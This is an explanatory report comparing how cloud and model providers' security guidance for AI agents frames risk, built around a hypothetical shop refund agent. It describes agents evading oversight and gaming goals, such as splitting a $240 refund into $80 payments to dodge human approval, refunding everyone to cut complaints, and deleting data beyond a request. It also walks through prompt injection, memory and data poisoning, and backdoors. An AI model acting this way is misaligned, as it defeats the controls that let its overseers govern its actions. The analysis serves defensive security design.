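# What AI agent security guidance from cloud and model providers assumes about risk

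## How security guidance shows what a provider expects to go wrong

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Businesses use agents to write and run code, file expenses and answer complaints. Most of these businesses pay a provider for the model, or for the cloud platform it runs on, rather than training the model themselves. Five large providers publish guidance on how their customers should deploy agents safely: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Here, "customer" means the organisation that builds or deploys the agent, not the members of the public who write to it.

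Security guidance for AI agents reflects assumptions about what might go wrong, even if nobody has written them down. Advice to scan incoming documents for hidden commands makes sense only if someone might be hiding them there, while advice to cap an agent's spending makes sense even without an attacker. In security engineering, a threat model is an explicit statement of what might go wrong, who or what would cause it, and what needs protecting. If a provider has not published its threat model in full, readers have to infer it from the controls the provider recommends.

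A "threat" can be an accident as well as an attack, though the word suggests an enemy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists some twenty definitions of *threat* in its glossary of security terms, most of which begin with "any circumstance or event" that could harm an organisation. Those would include a clerical error that wiped a database. NIST defines *threat modeling* more narrowly, as a form of risk assessment that covers "the attack and defense sides" of a system. An engineer who thinks in those terms imagines an attacker first, and may never consider an agent that does damage without one.

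### An agent that issues refunds

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, its tools, the environment it runs in (including the files and systems it can reach there), and a harness. The post uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails the model works under, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) extends the term to all the software around the model, including the loop that keeps the agent going. The wider definition is more useful because an agent needs software to run that loop.

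Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A shopper writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked. The harness adds this message to the model's input, below the shop's instructions (refund damaged goods within thirty days) and a list of tools (look up an order, issue a payment, send a reply). The model requests a lookup of order 4417. The harness runs it and adds the result, $38 paid by card nine days ago, to the input. The model then requests a $38 payment, and the harness passes the request to the payment system and adds the confirmation to the input. The model writes a reply to the shopper, and the loop ends. Nobody scripted this order of steps, and if the record had shown two kettles, the model might have asked the shopper which one was broken.

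The model in this example only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into a payment, so the shop can install a rule between the two steps. The model also receives all its input as one stream of text, with the shop's policy and the shopper's complaint side by side.

### The confused deputy

That single stream makes possible prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. A dishonest shopper could write in the complaint, perhaps in white text on a white background, that the finance department has approved a $900 payment to a new card. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of con that works on people.

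Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Engineers learned to prevent it with parameterised queries, which mark the typed text as data so the database cannot run it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may never be an equivalent fix for language models. His reason is that a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give the shop's instructions priority, or put markers around the shopper's text. Both make an attack harder, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data.

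David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In a confused deputy problem, someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that has it into doing it for them. Hardy's example is a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and it had no way to keep the two apart.

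The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it can spend the shop's money and a stranger can write instructions about what it should pay for. Hardy could solve the compiler's problem by redesigning the system so that a program had to show which authority it was using for each file. David C thinks that with language models the risk can be reduced but not eliminated, and that they may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

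If an agent will sometimes be fooled, it makes sense to limit what it can do. An external control is a limit that software outside the model enforces, such as a permission, a spending cap or a sandbox (a sealed-off space in which the agent runs). Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, so an agent that handles refunds can read orders but not the payroll. Computer scientists were recommending least privilege in the 1970s to guard against accidents and errors as well as attacks, so we can't infer much about what someone fears from their use of it.

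David C also passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between two developers on X, which says that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied literally, this would stop the refund agent from issuing refunds, because it has to read what shoppers write and shoppers have no right to issue payments. The shop could keep most of the benefit by having the model recommend a refund and ordinary code pay it only if the order exists, the sum is no more than the price, and the money goes back to the original card.

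Human approval, which requires a person to accept an action before the agent carries it out, is the remaining control that appears throughout this literature. A known weakness is approval fatigue, where people accept requests without reading them because there are too many. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that reviewers with too many decisions will approve by reflex.

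### Three classes of risk

A comparison of five companies needs a list of risks that none of them wrote. The US government supplied one on 8 January 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked for public comments on agent security. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside the flaws that agents share with all software, such as weak login systems, and names three classes of risk that come from an agent's use of a machine-learning model.

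The first class is adversarial attacks, which can happen while the agent is working, as with the line about the $900, or earlier, during training. If the shop trains its model further on old complaints, an attacker can use data poisoning, adding doctored complaints to the training data to teach the model to pay on false grounds.

The second class is models with intentionally placed backdoors. For example, someone with access to the refund agent's model could make it approve any claim that contains a certain odd phrase. The agent would still pass the shop's tests, because no tester would type the phrase. Backdoors overlap with poisoning, which CAISI classifies in two ways. The formal notice lists poisoning among the attacks, while NIST's announcement of 12 January, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, uses it as the example of an insecure model. A shop can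 guard its own data against doctored complaints, but it mostly has to trust the supplier that a model it bought has no backdoor.

The third class of risk, which needs no attacker, is that "uncompromised models" will behave in ways that threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of systems. CAISI's examples are models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. If the shop tells its agent to keep the number of open complaints low, the agent might refund everyone, including people whose kettles work, because shoppers who get their money back stop complaining.

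CAISI's wording for this class covers several things that providers treat very differently. A model error is a harmful action that comes from a mistake, such as misreading $38.00 as $3,800 and paying it. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals, or use of means, that its developer or user did not intend, as with the agent that refunds everyone. Misalignment is deliberate when the model knowingly acts against its instructions or hides what it is doing. An example is an agent that splits a $240 refund into three payments of $80 because the shop requires a person to approve any refund above $100 and the agent has worked out that nobody will look at the smaller ones. A provider can write at length about mistakes without mentioning deliberate misalignment, and a comparison that put all of these under "no attacker" would miss that omission.

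The class also doesn't clearly cover some harms. Confidentiality, availability and integrity are properties of data and systems. If an agent pays an unwarranted refund that it had permission to pay, the shop loses money, but all three properties may remain intact. Anthropic makes a similar point in its reply to CAISI.

### The documents and their purposes

The five companies' guidance comes in four forms, written for different readers. Product documentation sets out which settings an engineer should use. It is the closest to what a customer will actually do, but it can change overnight, so any reading of it holds only for the version of a given date. Security blogs argue for an approach and often promote a product as well. The AWS post on four principles, for example, summarizes the company's reply to CAISI, then matches the principles to features of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service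 for running agents. White papers, such as Google's 2025 paper on its approach to agent security, explain the reasoning at more length and mostly don't discuss specific settings.

The fourth form is the comment to government. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the CAISI docket, count more than 80 substantive replies, and all five providers replied. These replies are unusually easy to compare because everyone received the same questions, but the companies wrote them to influence a standards body and had already seen CAISI's three classes. If a company discusses misaligned objectives after an agency has raised them, that is weaker evidence of what it expects to go wrong than if it raises them unasked in its product documentation. If a risk appears in the comment but nowhere in the documentation, the provider evidently knows about it and has not told the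 engineer who is setting up the agent.

Omissions from the replies can also mislead. CAISI told respondents that they need not answer everything, and Wallsten and Oh Lam record that Amazon addressed all five groups of questions while Google dealt mainly with two, on threats and on security practices. Google wrote little about monitoring deployed agents, but that is weak evidence of its views on the subject. CAISI also asked people not to write about the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, so the absence of that subject is not evidence of how providers see the risk.

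### How to read a silence

A risk may be missing from a provider's guidance because the provider overlooked it, but there are three other explanations, each with real examples.

A provider that leaves a risk out of one page may cover it on another. Anthropic's guide to deploying its coding agent, Claude Code, opens its threat model with two causes of unintended actions, prompt injection and model error. Misalignment is not one of them, but the next sentence refers the reader to the system card, the report on a model's tests that Anthropic publishes with each release, and it would be unfair to judge the guide without it. That defense holds only if the other page exists and covers the risk. In its reply to CAISI, Anthropic (2026) describes a gap between three NIST documents. The one on attacks leaves out failures that come from design flaws, the one on misuse leaves out accidents, and the one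 on secure development leaves out deployment. Anthropic considers each boundary reasonable on its own, but says that none of the documents covers a well-functioning agent that does harm within its permissions.

A provider may also handle a risk itself. Only the company that trains a model can train it to behave differently, so a checklist for customers doesn't need to cover that work. OpenAI's explainer on prompt injection puts safety training first among the company's own defences. Anthropic describes training its model on ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing to ask. Customer guidance may omit misalignment for this reason. It is fair to criticise that guidance for leaving customers without advice on what to do if the training fails, but the omission doesn't show that the provider overlooked the risk.

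Lastly, the provider may think that a general control already covers the risk. AWS recommends what it calls a security box, a set of fixed limits outside the agent, and claims that "every interaction between the agent and the outside world passes through it". Someone who believes this has little reason to list the motives an agent might have for a bad payment, since the box blocks or allows the payment regardless of motive.

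Of the four, only an oversight is plainly an omission, and it is the hardest to prove because it leaves no trace. The workable approach is to rule out the others first by checking the company's other documents, then looking for a statement that the provider handles the matter in training, then for a control that would catch the case. Vague wording makes this harder. "Unintended action" may mean a mistake, an attack or misalignment, and the shop could not tell which from the payment log alone. Sometimes a clause makes the meaning clearer. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from November 2025, refers to agents that "misinterpret objectives or operate on compromised instructions", which names error and attack but not misalignment.

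To tell whether a control covers a failure, a reader has to check exactly what it limits. A limit of $100 per payment is an external control, and a provider that recommends it could say in good faith that it applies whatever the agent's reasons. But it doesn't stop an agent from splitting a $240 refund into three payments. Capping the total refunded per order at the order's price would stop that agent from paying out more than the shopper spent, but if the kettle did cost $240, the three payments would still go through without anyone's approval.

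## Amazon Web Services: limits enforced outside the model

AWS builds most of its advice on controls that work the same way whichever model runs the agent, such as a $100 payment limit. AWS rents out computing power, and it treats an agent as one more program running on its machines. *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision*, an AWS post for US federal agencies, suggests that an agency ask whether the agent runs where the agency's existing controls apply, instead of asking how to trust the AI. An agent on an employee's laptop can do everything the employee can do, while an agent on AWS has only the permissions of a role that somebody wrote for it. Those permissions "do not change based on what the model thinks".

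### Agency and autonomy

Some agents need stricter controls than others. In November 2025 AWS published the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix, which sorts agents by agency and autonomy. Agency is what an agent may do: which systems it can reach, which operations it can perform there and what it can change. Autonomy is how far it acts without people: when it runs, how it chooses between actions and whether somebody has to approve them. A refund agent that may pay any amount but needs a manager's approval each time has high agency and low autonomy. AWS separates the two because permissions limit agency, while autonomy calls for a person or system to monitor what the agent does.

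The matrix has four levels, which AWS calls scopes and illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings. At Scope 1 (no agency), a user asks when a colleague is free, the agent reads both calendars and suggests times, and the user books the meeting. At Scope 2 (prescribed agency), the agent also offers to send the invitation, and sends it once the user agrees. At Scope 3 (supervised agency), the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot without asking for approval. At Scope 4 (full agency), the agent acts without a user's request. In the example, another agent's summary of a video call records that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, and the scheduling agent finds a free slot and books it for all six.

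Agency and autonomy rise together in the matrix, from none at Scope 1 to full at Scope 4, so some agents don't clearly fit any scope. The refund agent with the cautious manager has too much agency for Scope 2 and too little autonomy for Scope 3, although AWS mentions high agency with low autonomy as a possible combination. An agent that starts itself every night to read the sales figures, and can change nothing, has the agency of Scope 1 and the autonomy of Scope 4. A customer with an agent like this has to mix controls from different scopes.

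AWS groups the controls under six headings, which it calls security dimensions. The lists grow with each scope, and the two ends look quite different:

| Security dimension | Scope 1 | Scope 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sign-in for users and services, read-only permissions | Continuous verification of the agent's identity |
| Data, memory and state | Permissions on files and other resources | Access that adapts to the agent's behaviour |
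| Audit and logging | Local activity logs | Continuous logging of behaviour, automatic linking of incidents |
| Agent and model controls | Isolated processes, checks on inputs and outputs | Anomaly detection, automatic containment |
| Agency perimeters and policies | Fixed limits on actions and resources | Limits that adjust themselves |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of steps | Several agents working together and finding new services as they run |

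People approve fewer actions as the scope rises, but AWS expects them to do more auditing and maintain more complicated controls. AWS also recommends that a system automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when something looks wrong, for instance by requiring a person to approve its actions again.

The fifth row is odd because the agents that run with the least supervision get the least fixed limits. On the current web page for its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS adds that a Scope 4 agent should never operate outside its designed purpose, but it doesn't explain how a limit that adjusts itself would identify that purpose. AWS's later advice relies much more on fixed limits.

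### The security box

AWS presents that advice as four principles drawn from its 2026 reply to CAISI. The first is that secure development practices apply to every part of an agent, including the model. When a program passes its old tests after a change, that is decent evidence that nothing has broken. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so AWS recommends adding tests of behaviour, simulated attacks and monitoring after release. The second is that traditional security controls still apply in full, because much of an agent is ordinary software with ordinary weaknesses.

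Few other respondents would have objected to either. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. NIST's own review of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that established security practice remains relevant but needs adapting.

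AWS's third principle, which it calls the most important for agent design, is that security should come from deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. A deterministic control always gives the same answer to the same request. AWS argues that models can't provide this security because they are "probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms". A developer can tell a model to stay out of the payroll, but the model can't reliably hold itself to that instruction, and a prompt injection may override it. AWS adds that trying to constrain an agent only through prompts or training works against the reason for using one, which is its ability to adapt to situations nobody planned for.

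So the security box has to set and enforce limits on which tools the agent can use, what operations it can perform with them and which data it can reach. The agent can plan freely within those limits. AWS claims that nobody can bypass the box by manipulating the model, because the model doesn't decide what is allowed.

Limits outside the model guard against the model's own errors as well as attackers. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that a model can "hallucinate harmful actions with complete confidence", and concludes that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted actor. It also says the model's plan can't be responsible for enforcing its own constraints.

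AWS expects the box to eventually include AI agents that limit other agents, because they could consider more context than fixed rules can. But those agents would be probabilistic too, so someone who could talk the refund agent into paying $900 might try the same story on the agent guarding it.

### Building the box in Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells the parts of such a box as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The service works with any model, whether or not the customer gets it through Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025). AWS therefore can't assume much about a model's training, which may be partly why it looks for security outside the model.

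Suppose the shop runs its refund agent there. The agent works inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which keeps it away from the files of other agents on the same hardware. It has its own identity, much like an employee's account, and AgentCore stores its credentials. It can also get access on behalf of a signed-in user, according to AWS's *release notes*. This helps with the confused deputy problem, because an agent that looks up orders with the shopper's own access can't open another shopper's order, whatever instructions someone hides in the complaint.

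When the model requests a tool, the request goes to a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Since March 2026, customers have been able to attach written policies to the gateway, and a security team can change these policies without touching the agent's code (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once policies are attached, the gateway blocks every request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. AWS gives the example of one policy that permits refunds below $500 and another that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Under these two policies, the gateway allows the $38 refund for the nine-day-old kettle and blocks the injected $900 payment. The gateway also leaves any tool that the policies would always block out of the agent's list of tools.

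A policy is reliable only if the facts it checks are accurate. Some facts, such as whether a customer has platinum status, come from the user's login token, and the model can't alter them. Others are values that the model writes into its request. The refund amount is fairly safe to rely on, because the payment system will pay the amount in the request. But in AWS's example the order date is also a value in the request, so if the model supplies the wrong date, the policy may allow a refund on an old order. To prevent this, the shop would need a refund tool that looks up the date itself.

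The policies are written in Cedar, a language AWS developed for authorisation rules. Staff can describe a rule in English and have a model translate it into Cedar. Software then checks the result with automated reasoning, which mathematically proves or disproves statements about the rules. It can catch a policy that permits no refunds because it requires customers to be both gold and platinum members, which nobody is. It can also catch a rule that allows gold members refunds under $100 when another rule forbids them refunds under $500. But it can't detect that the shop typed $500 when it meant $50, because the rule is still logical.

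Cedar also evaluates each request by itself. Its designers left out rules that depend on earlier events, partly to keep the rules easy to analyse. A $100 limit in Cedar would therefore miss a $240 refund split into payments of $80. AWS now supports a second language, Dogwood, to address this. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (version of 27 November 2026) describes rules that take into account earlier events in a session, for example by keeping a running total under a budget or requiring an approval before a transfer. With a running total, the shop could stop the second $80 payment. But the rule covers only one session, so an agent could still make all three payments in separate conversations.

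Policies can also use Bedrock Guardrails, filters that use small AI models to detect things like prompt injection. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) dates this addition to June. A rule might block any request with a high attack score. The rule is deterministic, but the score is a model's estimate, so using such a rule brings some model uncertainty back into how limits are enforced.

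The gateway has no effect on traffic that bypasses it. If the refund agent has a direct connection to the payment system, it can pay without any policy check. The box is comprehensive, as AWS describes it, only if the customer closes every other route.

AWS extended the approach on 1 December 2026 with a preview of a service called Greenlight. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes it as a way to turn a company's guidelines for agents into strict rules and prove that the agents will stay within them. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that it also looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. At the shop, permission to change the card on a shopper's account and permission to send refunds to that card might each look harmless, but together they would let the agent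 pay anyone.

In the remarks quoted in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026), AWS chief executive Matt Garman made the case for Greenlight without mentioning an attacker. He said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%. The exact figure is closer to 37%, and it assumes that each loop fails independently and that one failure ruins the task. At an error rate of 1%, the success rate falls that far after only 100 loops. Proving that an agent stays within its rules helps with errors that break a rule, but an agent that refunds the wrong one of two $38 kettles has probably not broken any.

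### Autonomy earned by a record

The fourth principle covers actions that an agent's access allows but that a customer may not want it to take alone. AWS recommends that a person make the final decision before an agent changes valuable production data, starts a financial transaction or sends sensitive information outside the organisation. The organisation keeps a record of what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. Once the record is good enough, people can review those actions after the fact instead of approving them in advance, and eventually the agent can carry them out on its own.

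An agent earns this freedom for one type of operation at a time. The refund agent might be allowed to refund broken kettles on its own but still need approval to close an account. The organisation can also take the freedom back, and AWS expects some limits to remain for the foreseeable future however well an agent performs, because certain actions would have unacceptable consequences. AWS gives no figure for how good an agent's record has to be. By Garman's arithmetic, an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would look excellent to someone checking each step but would still fail most tasks of 1,000 steps.

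AWS also warns that requiring approval for every action shifts liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". The shop could blame a clerk who reflexively approved a bad refund, even if it had sent the clerk 400 requests that morning. AWS recommends keeping human approval for actions with serious consequences and not requiring it for routine ones.

Reflexive approval would also make the record less useful. If the clerk accepts everything, the clerk's decisions will match the agent's recommendations almost perfectly, whether or not the refunds were right. The shop would have to rely on the last part of the record, what happened afterwards, and a wrongly paid refund may never be discovered because the shopper who got the money has no reason to complain.

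AWS's advice to federal agencies partly conflicts with this warning. In it, AWS tells customers to start at Scope 2, which it describes as a person approving each action. A customer who follows both would have to move low-risk actions out of approval fairly soon. The safeguards AWS lists for Scope 2 are strong sign-in for approvers, signed decisions and approvals that expire. These make it harder to forge an approval or reuse an old one, but a tired clerk's approval would still pass them all. AWS also recommends regularly training approvers in what agents can do and how they fail, which might help a little.

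### Attacks, mistakes and misalignment

AWS doesn't sort the risks it names by cause, but most of them fit one of the three classes from NIST's request. It gives adversarial attacks plenty of attention. Besides prompt injection, it warns of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in what an agent stores between sessions. A false note that the finance department had approved payments to new cards could affect how the refund agent deals with other shoppers weeks later. AWS also describes the confused deputy, in which a person or service with few permissions gains more through an agent. This is an attack when somebody exploits it on purpose, but the definition would also cover an employee who asks an HR agent for a colleague's salary out of curiosity.

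AWS hardly discusses backdoors, the second class. Its most relevant warning is that an agent's supply chain includes models, plugins and tool servers as well as code. A security box would limit the damage from a model with a backdoor but wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Excess privilege doesn't belong to any one class. It causes no harm by itself, but it makes an attack, a backdoor or a mistake more damaging.

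AWS names several failures in the third class, where an uncompromised model causes the harm. Agents may misinterpret business rules, miss an ambiguity that a person would notice, or cross an unwritten boundary that everyone in the company understands. These are model errors, but behavioural drift is harder to classify. AWS's post on the four principles links it to model updates, revised prompts and new tools, so a customer can cause it through its own maintenance. Drift might lead to more mistakes or to an agent that pursues something its owner didn't intend.

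The Scoping Matrix comes closer to addressing misalignment in its advice on the higher scopes. For Scope 3, AWS wants customers to check that agents "remain aligned with original human intent" during long tasks. For Scope 4, it is concerned about agents that expand their own capabilities without authorisation or disable human oversight. An attacker could cause either, but AWS lists adversarial manipulation of the oversight channels as a separate concern, which suggests that it also had the agent's own conduct in mind. AWS published the matrix about seven weeks before CAISI asked about misaligned objectives, so it wasn't responding to CAISI's list.

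Its remedies for these cases are less substantial than its remedies for attacks. They include tamper-proof override mechanisms, regular alignment tests, and reward modelling, in which developers train a second model to score the first one's behaviour and use the scores to train the first to behave better. A customer who rents a finished model usually can't retrain it this way. The most concrete measure is in the later post on the four principles, where AWS advises keeping logs out of the agent's reach, just as a company wouldn't let employees edit their own audit logs.

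AWS's post summarizing its reply to CAISI doesn't mention misaligned objectives or specification gaming, though the more detailed reply may. In its post on Cedar, AWS describes alignment training as one of the controls that prompt injection or hallucination can bypass, but doesn't mention the possibility that the training itself gave the model the wrong goals.

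## Microsoft: agents as identities to be governed

Microsoft treats an agent more like a new employee, while AWS treats it as a program. Microsoft sells Entra, a directory of companies' employee accounts, and its advice on agents follows the life of an account. Somebody registers the agent, administrators give it permissions and monitor what it does, and somebody eventually closes the account. In *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents*, a 2025 post, Sakhnov, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for identity, recommends approaching an agent's security like working with a junior employee. He reports that customers first ask whether they know which agents they have.

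Sakhnov gives five reasons why agents are a new kind of risk. They can start work without a prompt from a person. They run continuously and keep their access for a long time. Their workings are hard to audit, especially when a language model drives them. Staff with no technical training can create them, so a company may end up with many that nobody has recorded. And they call other agents and services, which creates dependencies that are hard to monitor.

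None of the five requires an attacker. A forgotten agent that can still reach the shop's payment system is a liability even if it has never misbehaved. Sakhnov says agents can fail through task drift, in which an agent wanders off course during a long job, and through prompt injection, which Microsoft calls XPIA. He offers prompt shields, which filter for malicious instructions, against injection, but only the general guardrails and monitoring that any junior employee would get against drift.

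### An account for the refund agent

If the shop built its refund agent on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for making and running agents, the agent would get its own identity in Entra, which would start with no permissions. The shop would assign it roles, each with a set of permissions, and Foundry would issue a limited access token when the agent called a tool (SudhaS, 2026). That post, *Securing Azure AI Agents* on a Microsoft developer blog, gives the example of an agent that summarises documents. Its role lets it read the files but not change or delete them, which prevents accidental damage and limits what an attacker could do with the agent.

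Microsoft's more detailed *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) recommends that each agent have a named owner and a written purpose, and that roles match small tasks instead of departments. The refund agent might have one role for reading orders and another for issuing payments, and hold the payment role only while it deals with a particular complaint. Its identity stays the same from task to task, so the shop can follow its history. Microsoft also tells customers to practise shutting agents down, because a shutdown is useless unless it cancels the agent's credentials and tokens.

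Microsoft expects permissions to grow through ordinary carelessness. In its example, a team gives an agent a broad role for reading data because it is quick. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, grants it more access than intended, and never reviews the decision. Access to email, files, support tickets and code may also look harmless when each system is considered separately, but together these permissions let an agent do things that nobody authorised as a whole.

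The identity also matters after something goes wrong. Microsoft wants logs to record which agent acted, in which role, on whose behalf and on what resource. It describes an agent that automates a repair and deletes something it shouldn't have. There is no attacker and the logs exist, but the investigation stalls because nobody settled whether the agent was acting under its own authority or a user's. According to Microsoft, teams need these records to reconstruct intent, but the records mostly capture authority. If the refund agent overpaid a shopper, the log would show the agent and its role but not the cause.

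### Guardrails on inputs, tool calls and outputs

An agent can do harm with permissions it properly holds, so Microsoft adds a second set of controls called guardrails. These use classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into categories. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* (version of 6 June 2026) lists four points where classifiers can check an agent: the user's message, the agent's request to a tool, the tool's response and the final answer. If a classifier detects a risk, the guardrail blocks that step. At the shop, one check might catch a hidden instruction in a complaint, and if it missed the instruction, another might stop the payment request.

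A customer could easily miss the gaps in these guardrails. Agent guardrails were still in preview in June, and they covered only agents built in Foundry's own agent service. The shop could register an agent built elsewhere but could not apply these guardrails to it. An agent's guardrail also replaces the one on its model, so if the shop wrote an agent guardrail that omitted tool calls, nothing would scan them. Microsoft's *Guided set up* adds spotlighting, a way of marking outside text so that the model is less likely to obey it, for agents that call external tools. The Microsoft overview lists spotlighting as unsupported for agents, though the two documents may describe different releases.

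Ten of the twelve risks on the June list apply to agents. Nine concern offensive content, attacks, copyrighted material or personal data. The tenth, task adherence, covers an agent doing something other than what the user asked.

Microsoft's *Task adherence* (version of 21 May 2026) describes a check on an agent's tool calls. Before a tool runs, the developer's software sends the conversation, the list of tools and the agent's planned call to a Microsoft service. The service reports whether it has detected a mismatch between the call and the user's request and gives its reason, and the developer decides whether to block the call or pass it to a person. In one example, an employee asks how much annual leave they have left and the agent prepares to book some. In another, a user asks to see recent calendar events and the agent prepares to delete them. Neither example involves an attacker. Microsoft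 calls these tool calls "misaligned", meaning only that they don't match the request. The cause could be anything from a misread sentence to a model with aims of its own.

This check is less useful when the person making the request isn't the one whose money is at stake. If a shopper asks for $900 on a new card, a $900 payment matches the request, so another guardrail would have to detect the attack. The agent that splits a $240 refund into three payments might pass too, since the shopper did ask for a refund. The service would need access to the shop's approval rule to detect the violation. Microsoft announced the feature as a check against the agent's instructions and policies, but the worked examples in the documentation all compare the agent's action with what the user said.

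### Defence in depth

Microsoft's 2026 post *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* arranges the controls in four layers: the model, the safety system (filters and logs), the application (permissions and workflows) and "positioning", which is what a company tells users about the agent. Microsoft considers the application layer decisive because it is the only one that an agent's builders fully control. Like AWS, Microsoft doesn't think training can guarantee a model's behaviour, though it gives the other layers more credit than AWS does.

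Much of the advice for the application layer repeats the points about identity and least privilege. Microsoft also warns against the "everything agent", which has many tools and a vague job, and recommends several narrow agents instead.

Microsoft's advice on human approval comes closest to describing an agent that works against its own controls. It warns developers not to let the model decide when a person should review an action, because an adversarial prompt or an ambiguous instruction could lead the model to skip the review. Microsoft adds that a model that "reasons its way out of escalating" is doing exactly what the review was supposed to catch. Code should therefore trigger the review. At the shop, ordinary software would hold any refund above $100, regardless of the model's judgment. This works equally well against a model that tries to avoid review, provided the software adds up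 the refunds on each order.

The post also lists five types of threat that agents introduce: hijacking, "intent breaking", leaks of sensitive data, supply chain compromise and inappropriate reliance. The post doesn't define "intent breaking", which could cover either an attack or drift. Microsoft explains what it means by intent in separate guidance from March 2026.

### Whose intent counts

*Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of intent. User intent is what a person wants the agent to do. Developer intent is what its makers built it for, role-based intent is its job in a particular organisation, and organisational intent consists of that organisation's policies and legal duties. When these conflict, organisational intent comes first, followed by role-based, developer and user intent.

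One of their examples is an agent that a developer built to sort email. If a user tells it to delete a message, it shouldn't do so without explicit authorisation, because deleting is outside its purpose. By the same reasoning, if a shopper wants $900 but shop policy limits refunds to the price paid, the refund agent should refuse or consult a person. If the policy permits a request but the request is unclear, the agent should ask what the user means.

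All four kinds of intent belong to people or organisations, not the model. The conflicts that Copty and colleagues describe all begin with a user's request, which the agent should refuse, clarify or carry out. Their ranking sets which instruction an agent should follow, which assumes the agent is trying to follow one. They don't discuss an agent that understands the ranking but pursues some other aim.

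The guidance could still help stop or reveal some of such an agent's misaligned actions, even if nobody knows its motive. Copty and colleagues want customers to write down each kind of intent, enforce it through permissions, test the agent against it and watch for actions outside the agent's scope. These measures work less well when the written intent is itself the problem. If the shop writes down that it wants few open complaints, the agent that refunds everyone achieves that goal and might pass a test based on it.

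Microsoft has used "alignment" in a similarly narrow way. *Beware of double agents* (2025), by Charlie Bell, then head of Microsoft's security business, pairs alignment with containment. Containment means limiting what an agent can do and monitoring it. Alignment means using training and prompts to keep the agent to its intended purpose, and Bell mostly discusses it as resistance to people who try to corrupt or divert the agent. Unlike a double agent in a spy novel, who knows which side they are on, Microsoft's agents become double agents because outsiders exploit them, or because somebody gave them too much access or, as Microsoft puts it elsewhere, "the wrong instructions".

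### The Red Team's taxonomy

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, takes a wider view of what can go wrong. Its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) lists 27 failure modes. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued failures from tests of Microsoft's own agents, asked other groups in the company to vet the list and interviewed outside developers. It also considered systems that didn't exist yet, so some entries are predictions.

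The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure affects the responsible use of AI, typically by harming users or society. The taxonomy defines both by their result, regardless of whether anyone caused the failure on purpose, but it lists nearly all attacks as security failures. Thirteen of the sixteen security entries describe attacks, whereas all eleven safety entries can happen without one. The three exceptions among the security entries are excessive agency, loss of data provenance (losing track of where data came from and who may see it) and insufficient isolation, though even the example of insufficient isolation involves an attacker.

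Some of the examples involve no attacker. Under excessive agency, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and an agent with full access to the HR system fires the employee without consulting the manager. Under misinterpretation, a user discussing one database record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In a third example, an agent assigned to add entries to a nearly full database deletes all the old entries to make room. Bryan and colleagues describe this as putting an objective ahead of safety. It is also close to specification gaming.

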